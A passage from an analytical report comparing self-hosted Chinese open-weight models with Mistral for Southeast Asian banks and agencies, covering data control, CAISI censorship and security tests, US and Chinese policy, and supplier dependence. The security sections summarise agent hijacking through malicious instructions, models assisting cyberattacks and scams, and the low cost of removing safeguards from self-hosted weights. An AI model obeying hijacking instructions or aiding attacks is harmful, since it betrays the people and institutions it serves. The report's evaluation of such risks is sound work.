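Control over operations means the customer can deploy, monitor and improve the system without giving up the "learning loop" to an outside platform. In the Indonesian bank's branch system, for example, employees would correct bad answers, and the bank would keep those corrections and could use them to train the next version.

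The table applies these definitions to three ways of getting a model.

| Control over | Qwen, self-hosted | Chinese hosted service | Mistral model, self-hosted, with Mistral's engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Stays on the customer's machines | Goes to the provider's machines, in China or elsewhere | Stays on the customer's machines, though Mistral's engineers may see some of it |
| Intelligence | Customer can retrain the model and keep it | Provider can change or withdraw the model | Customer can retrain the model and keep it |
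| Computing | Customer chooses the machines | Provider chooses the machines | Customer chooses the machines |
| Operations | Customer's own staff, or a local firm | Provider runs the model, customer runs the software around it | Customer, with Mistral's help at first |

The two self-hosted columns differ mainly in the last row. A bank with no AI specialists has full control over a downloaded Qwen model in principle, but it has nobody to monitor the model or notice when its answers get worse. Mistral's engineers can help with that, though the bank may come to depend on them.

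The Chinese hosted service gives the customer the least control, but most of its weaknesses come from hosting and also apply to Mistral's hosted service. Even when a customer picks the European or American region, Mistral allows "limited, safeguarded transfers" to subcontractors outside it. An Indonesian bank that used the service would send its data to another continent, while Alibaba has data centres nearby. Mistral's planned service on Singtel's machines should fix this for customers in Singapore.

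### Why self-hosting keeps data in-house

When an employee asks a self-hosted model a question, the bank's own computer works out the answer from the weights. The company that trained the model, whether Alibaba or Mistral, takes no part and doesn't learn that the question was asked.

The weights can't open an internet connection by themselves, but other software on the same machine can. The bank's engineers therefore have to check the program that runs the model and decide which connections it may make, whether the model is French or Chinese. On a network with no outside connection, like the one HTX planned for Phoenix, a Qwen model would be just as isolated as a Mistral one.

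Agents make this harder. A model that only answers questions can't send a customer's file anywhere, but an agent with access to email might send one by mistake or because an outsider has misled it. Some models are easier to mislead than others, so the choice of model does matter here, but the bank's main protection is to limit what the agent can reach.

### What still depends on the maker

A downloaded model doesn't improve unless someone retrains it. The maker decides whether to publish the next version and on what terms. Alibaba and Mistral have both kept some models closed, so a customer can't be sure that either company's next flagship will be as open as the last.

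Fixes also take longer to reach a self-hosted model. When a developer finds a weakness in its model, it can correct its hosted service the same day. A customer running its own copy has to wait for new weights, install them, and repeat its training and tests. A support contract with Mistral or Alibaba Cloud could make this easier by giving the customer engineers to call.

The effects of the maker's training also stay in the weights. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese models, warns that developers can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Each copy keeps the original's behaviour and can take months to replace. This is true of any open-weight model, including Mistral's, so whether it should worry a customer depends on how the original behaves.

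### Tests for political censorship

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has done much of the public testing. According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), CAISI published five reports on Chinese open-weight models between January 2025 and August 2026, and found that the models had serious security weaknesses and closely matched the Chinese Communist Party's positions.

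In November 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking for censorship. It asked the model questions in English, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic and compared the answers with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points on each subject. The score is the average percentage of those talking points that an answer agrees with. CAISI put the same questions to OpenAI's GPT-5, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B and two versions of DeepSeek's R1.

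Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese, meaning that its average answer agreed with about a quarter of the party's points, not that it censored a quarter of its answers. The score was roughly the same as that of the later version of R1, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. Kimi scored 7% in English and showed very little censorship in Spanish and Arabic.

Chinese is an official language of Singapore, and millions of Malaysians speak it, so a company in either country could run a chatbot that gives balanced answers in English and slanted ones in Chinese. The low scores in Spanish and Arabic are a hopeful sign for Malay, Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese, but CAISI didn't test those four languages.

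How much this matters also depends on what the model is used for. A slant on Taiwan will rarely affect an answer about the documents needed to open a bank account, but it could do real harm in a school's study assistant or a newspaper's search tool.

### Tests for security

CAISI's security tests cover two risks. One is that an outsider takes control of a customer's agent, which CAISI calls agent hijacking. The other is that the model helps people do harm, for instance through a cyberattack.

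Hijacking is the more direct risk for a company that uses the model. In a 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running on American models. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, presented the evaluation as proof that DeepSeek lagged in security as well as ability.

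The newer results are more mixed. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 8 July, three weeks after the model came out, and found that it was potentially harder to hijack than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. Its safety rules were also harder to bypass. But those rules allowed it to help develop cyberattacks, and it refused fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with. Just Security reports that one of DeepSeek's models had complied with every CAISI request for help with hacking and online scams.

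CAISI adds that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however strong they are. The House committees estimate that this takes a few thousand dollars of computing. They also describe break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October 2026, in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese-made tool running on a DeepSeek model. This is a good reason for banks to improve their defences but not to avoid DeepSeek, because an attacker can use the model against a bank in Jakarta whether that bank runs DeepSeek, Mistral or no AI at all.

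CAISI is not neutral. When it published the DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", a warning that would cover French AI too. Still, CAISI reported results that favour GLM-5.2 in its assessment of the Chinese model, and called it probably the most capable open-weight model available when it was released. This suggests the agency wasn't only trying to discredit Chinese AI.

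These comparisons did not include Mistral's models, so they don't show that Mistral is safer. Mistral may not be much stricter about cyber tasks, since Large 4 did well on a test that several leading closed models refused to do. Mistral also began offering GLM-5.2 on its own platform less than a month after CAISI published its assessment. A customer who uses GLM through Mistral gets a European host, but the model still behaves as Z.ai trained it to.

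### Can further training remove these traits?

Training can remove much of a model's censorship if the people doing it know what to look for. Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained DeepSeek's R1 to do this in early 2025, using examples on about 300 subjects that the Chinese government censors. Researchers at Northeastern University later found that a smaller version of the retrained model discussed such subjects, but that a compressed copy of it again gave some answers that matched Beijing's positions. Many companies in Southeast Asia run compressed copies because they fit on cheaper machines, so these companies should test the exact copy they plan to use.

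Training a Chinese model for some other purpose may leave its censorship in place. NurAI, the Malaysian chatbot designed to follow Islamic law, still gave answers that favoured Beijing's position on the Uyghurs, who are mostly Muslim. AI Singapore trains Qwen on regional languages and culture, which might change some political answers as a side effect.

Retraining a model to stop refusing political questions can also make it less likely to refuse dangerous ones, so a customer would need to test for both. A large bank could do this in a few weeks. A small company would more likely choose a model that doesn't need the work, which makes small companies among Mistral's more natural customers, provided that someone tests its models in the same way.

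### Pressure from Washington

In the summer of 2026, the US government began to treat Chinese open-weight models as a separate problem. Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* reported that the Trump administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List. American firms need a licence to export certain goods and technology to listed companies. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, had accused Moonshot of building an internal system to copy the abilities of American models on a large scale.

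He was describing distillation, which AI Singapore also uses, but with published models. American companies forbid customers to distill their closed models. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of doing so, "likely with Chinese government awareness". These six developers make almost every Chinese model that a company in Southeast Asia is likely to use. The agencies allege that the six extracted billions of tokens from American models, and that Alibaba used some of them to improve Qwen.

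The House committees published their report in November, after seven months of work that included questioning Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor about their use of Chinese models. The committees compare these models to Huawei network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove such equipment. The committees want the United States to build a competitive open-weight alternative, find out where Chinese models are already running, and work with allies on lasting rules.

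None of this stops a bank in Indonesia from running Qwen. An Entity List entry restricts what American firms may sell to the Chinese developer, but it doesn't ban anyone from using weights the developer has already published. The committees' proposals are not law, and American opinion is divided. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, dismissed the concerns and said excellent open-source models "should be used".

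The effects in Southeast Asia would probably be indirect. A Vietnamese software firm with American clients might have to tell them which models its products contain, and replace any Chinese ones. Governments also have to consider their relations with the United States, which controls exports of the chips they want for their data centres. Using a French model is a way for such firms and governments to avoid disputes with American clients or officials.

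Mistral's platform helps customers less if they use it to run GLM. GLM's developer, Z.ai, is already on the Entity List, and the House committees devote an annex to its links with the Chinese military's cyber force. The listing doesn't prevent Mistral from hosting Z.ai's published weights, but a customer who chose Mistral for political reasons would want to stay with Mistral's own models.

### Beijing's offer, and its limits

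China presents its open models as a benefit to the world. In July 2026, Xi Jinping attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time and opened the event. Lim and Wen report that he promised to support open-source models and to provide AI as an "international public good". He also warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices", and launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which will be based in Shanghai. Many analysts see the organization as a rival to Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals.

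The offer appeals to countries that can't afford to train their own models, and the models are free to download. But that same month, Lawfare reported that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. In November, the House committees still said only that Beijing had reportedly considered restricting the most advanced models. They also quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who wrote about combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", meaning users would find it hard to leave. The committees chose the quotation to support their case, but MERICS also sees a risk that Europe will quickly become dependent on Chinese models.

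If Beijing did restrict exports, companies could keep using the copies they had but would lose access to later versions, at least officially. A cautious customer can prepare by storing copies of the models it uses and keeping its training examples in a form that works with any base model, as AI Singapore does. That costs very little and would protect the customer equally well if Mistral or Alibaba stopped publishing weights for commercial reasons.

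### Dependable access and a choice of suppliers

Commentators in the region's press tend to worry less about where a model comes from than about whether customers can rely on it. Zenobia Chan argues in The Straits Times that dependence on a supplier becomes a vulnerability when the customer can't replace it quickly, affordably and without serious disruption. By this standard, a company that can replace its Chinese model within a week is less vulnerable than one that would need a year to replace a European system.

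Chan also points out that dependence extends beyond the model to chips, cloud services, electricity and undersea cables. A cheap trial can become expensive to expand. A public agency may find it impractical to move its system to another provider once its staff have built their work around it.

Chan thinks it would be unwise for most governments in the region to try to build everything themselves, and expects them to hedge between suppliers instead. But a government that hedges risks ending up with several suppliers and being unable to replace any of them. If an agency runs one essential system on Qwen and another on a Mistral model, and neither system can run on the other's model, the agency is exposed to problems with both suppliers. To benefit from having a choice, it has to test a second model for each important system and keep its software easy to move.

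Another opinion article, Eco-Business' *Southeast Asia and AI adoption*, compares the region's search for some autonomy between China and the United States to Cold War strategies, and leaves open whether the region can succeed.

### Mistral as a third option

Mistral says customers don't have to choose between American and Chinese providers. It told Ang that companies "do not have to rely on closed-source model providers", and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said at a conference in Singapore that open models let customers control the technology without external dependencies, according to Computer Weekly's *How Mistral is driving growth through open source and enterprise AI*. When Mistral announced its computing business, it said countries in Europe, the Middle East, Asia and the Southern Hemisphere were waiting for an alternative to those providers.

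If Washington and Beijing both restricted access to their best models, a capable developer based elsewhere would be valuable even to customers who normally used something cheaper. Fortune (2026) reports that Daniela Braga, who runs the data company Defined.ai, argued in June that Europe and the Middle East are needed as counterweights to keep the United States and China from controlling the most advanced AI between them.

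However, the announcement in which Mistral offered an alternative to American providers also called it a "premier NVIDIA partner" and promised tens of thousands of chips of the kind Nvidia designs. Mistral trained Large 4 on Nvidia chips, and HTX used them to train Phoenix. Timothée Lacroix, Mistral's technology chief, acknowledged at the same event as Braga that Europe has no equivalent. If the US government restricted chip sales to a Southeast Asian country, Mistral couldn't supply a replacement.

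Chinese models may even give customers more choice of hardware. Chan notes that American export controls have given Chinese developers a strong reason to make their models work on Chinese chips. The plan to run DeepSeek in Malaysia relied on Huawei chips. Using those chips would cause political trouble, so for many customers the advantage is only theoretical. But a customer that wants to be independent of American hardware has little reason to prefer Mistral.

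Mistral's owners come from several countries. The Dutch company ASML became its largest shareholder in 2025 with about 11%, 凤凰网 reports. Unless ASML bought more shares in the September 2026 round, its stake has since fallen to between 9% and 10%. Other owners include Samsung, which is South Korean, and PSG Equity, which is American. Deutsche Telekom announced a €100 million investment on 19 November, the day before the Singapore opening, according to *法國獨角獸 Mistral AI 設新加坡為亞太總部 擴編 200 人研發團隊* (方, 2026).

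A minority investor can't normally read customers' data or switch off their models, so Mistral's ownership matters less than its chips. The mix of owners could even reassure customers, since no single government backs them. But Mistral is less independent of the United States than the phrase "third option" suggests, because American companies provide some of its capital and nearly all of its essential hardware.

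A harder objection follows from the case Mistral's own supporters make for it. In Mistral's August announcement, Olivier Sichel, who heads the French state investment institution Caisse des Dépôts, said that "innovating without relying on foreign actors is an imperative for Europe". An Indonesian minister could say the same about Indonesia, and Mistral would be one of the foreign actors. Mistral is subject to French and EU law, and it plans up to a gigawatt of computing capacity by 2030 as part of its effort to secure supply for Europe. If capacity ran short, European customers with multi-year commitments would have a strong claim to be served first.

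DSO, the Singaporean defence laboratory, is better protected than most customers against a break with Mistral because it has been learning to manage without the company. A break would slow its work but wouldn't end it. A customer that only installs a finished Mistral model gets much less protection, and could get about the same protection by keeping a tested Qwen or Gemma model in reserve.
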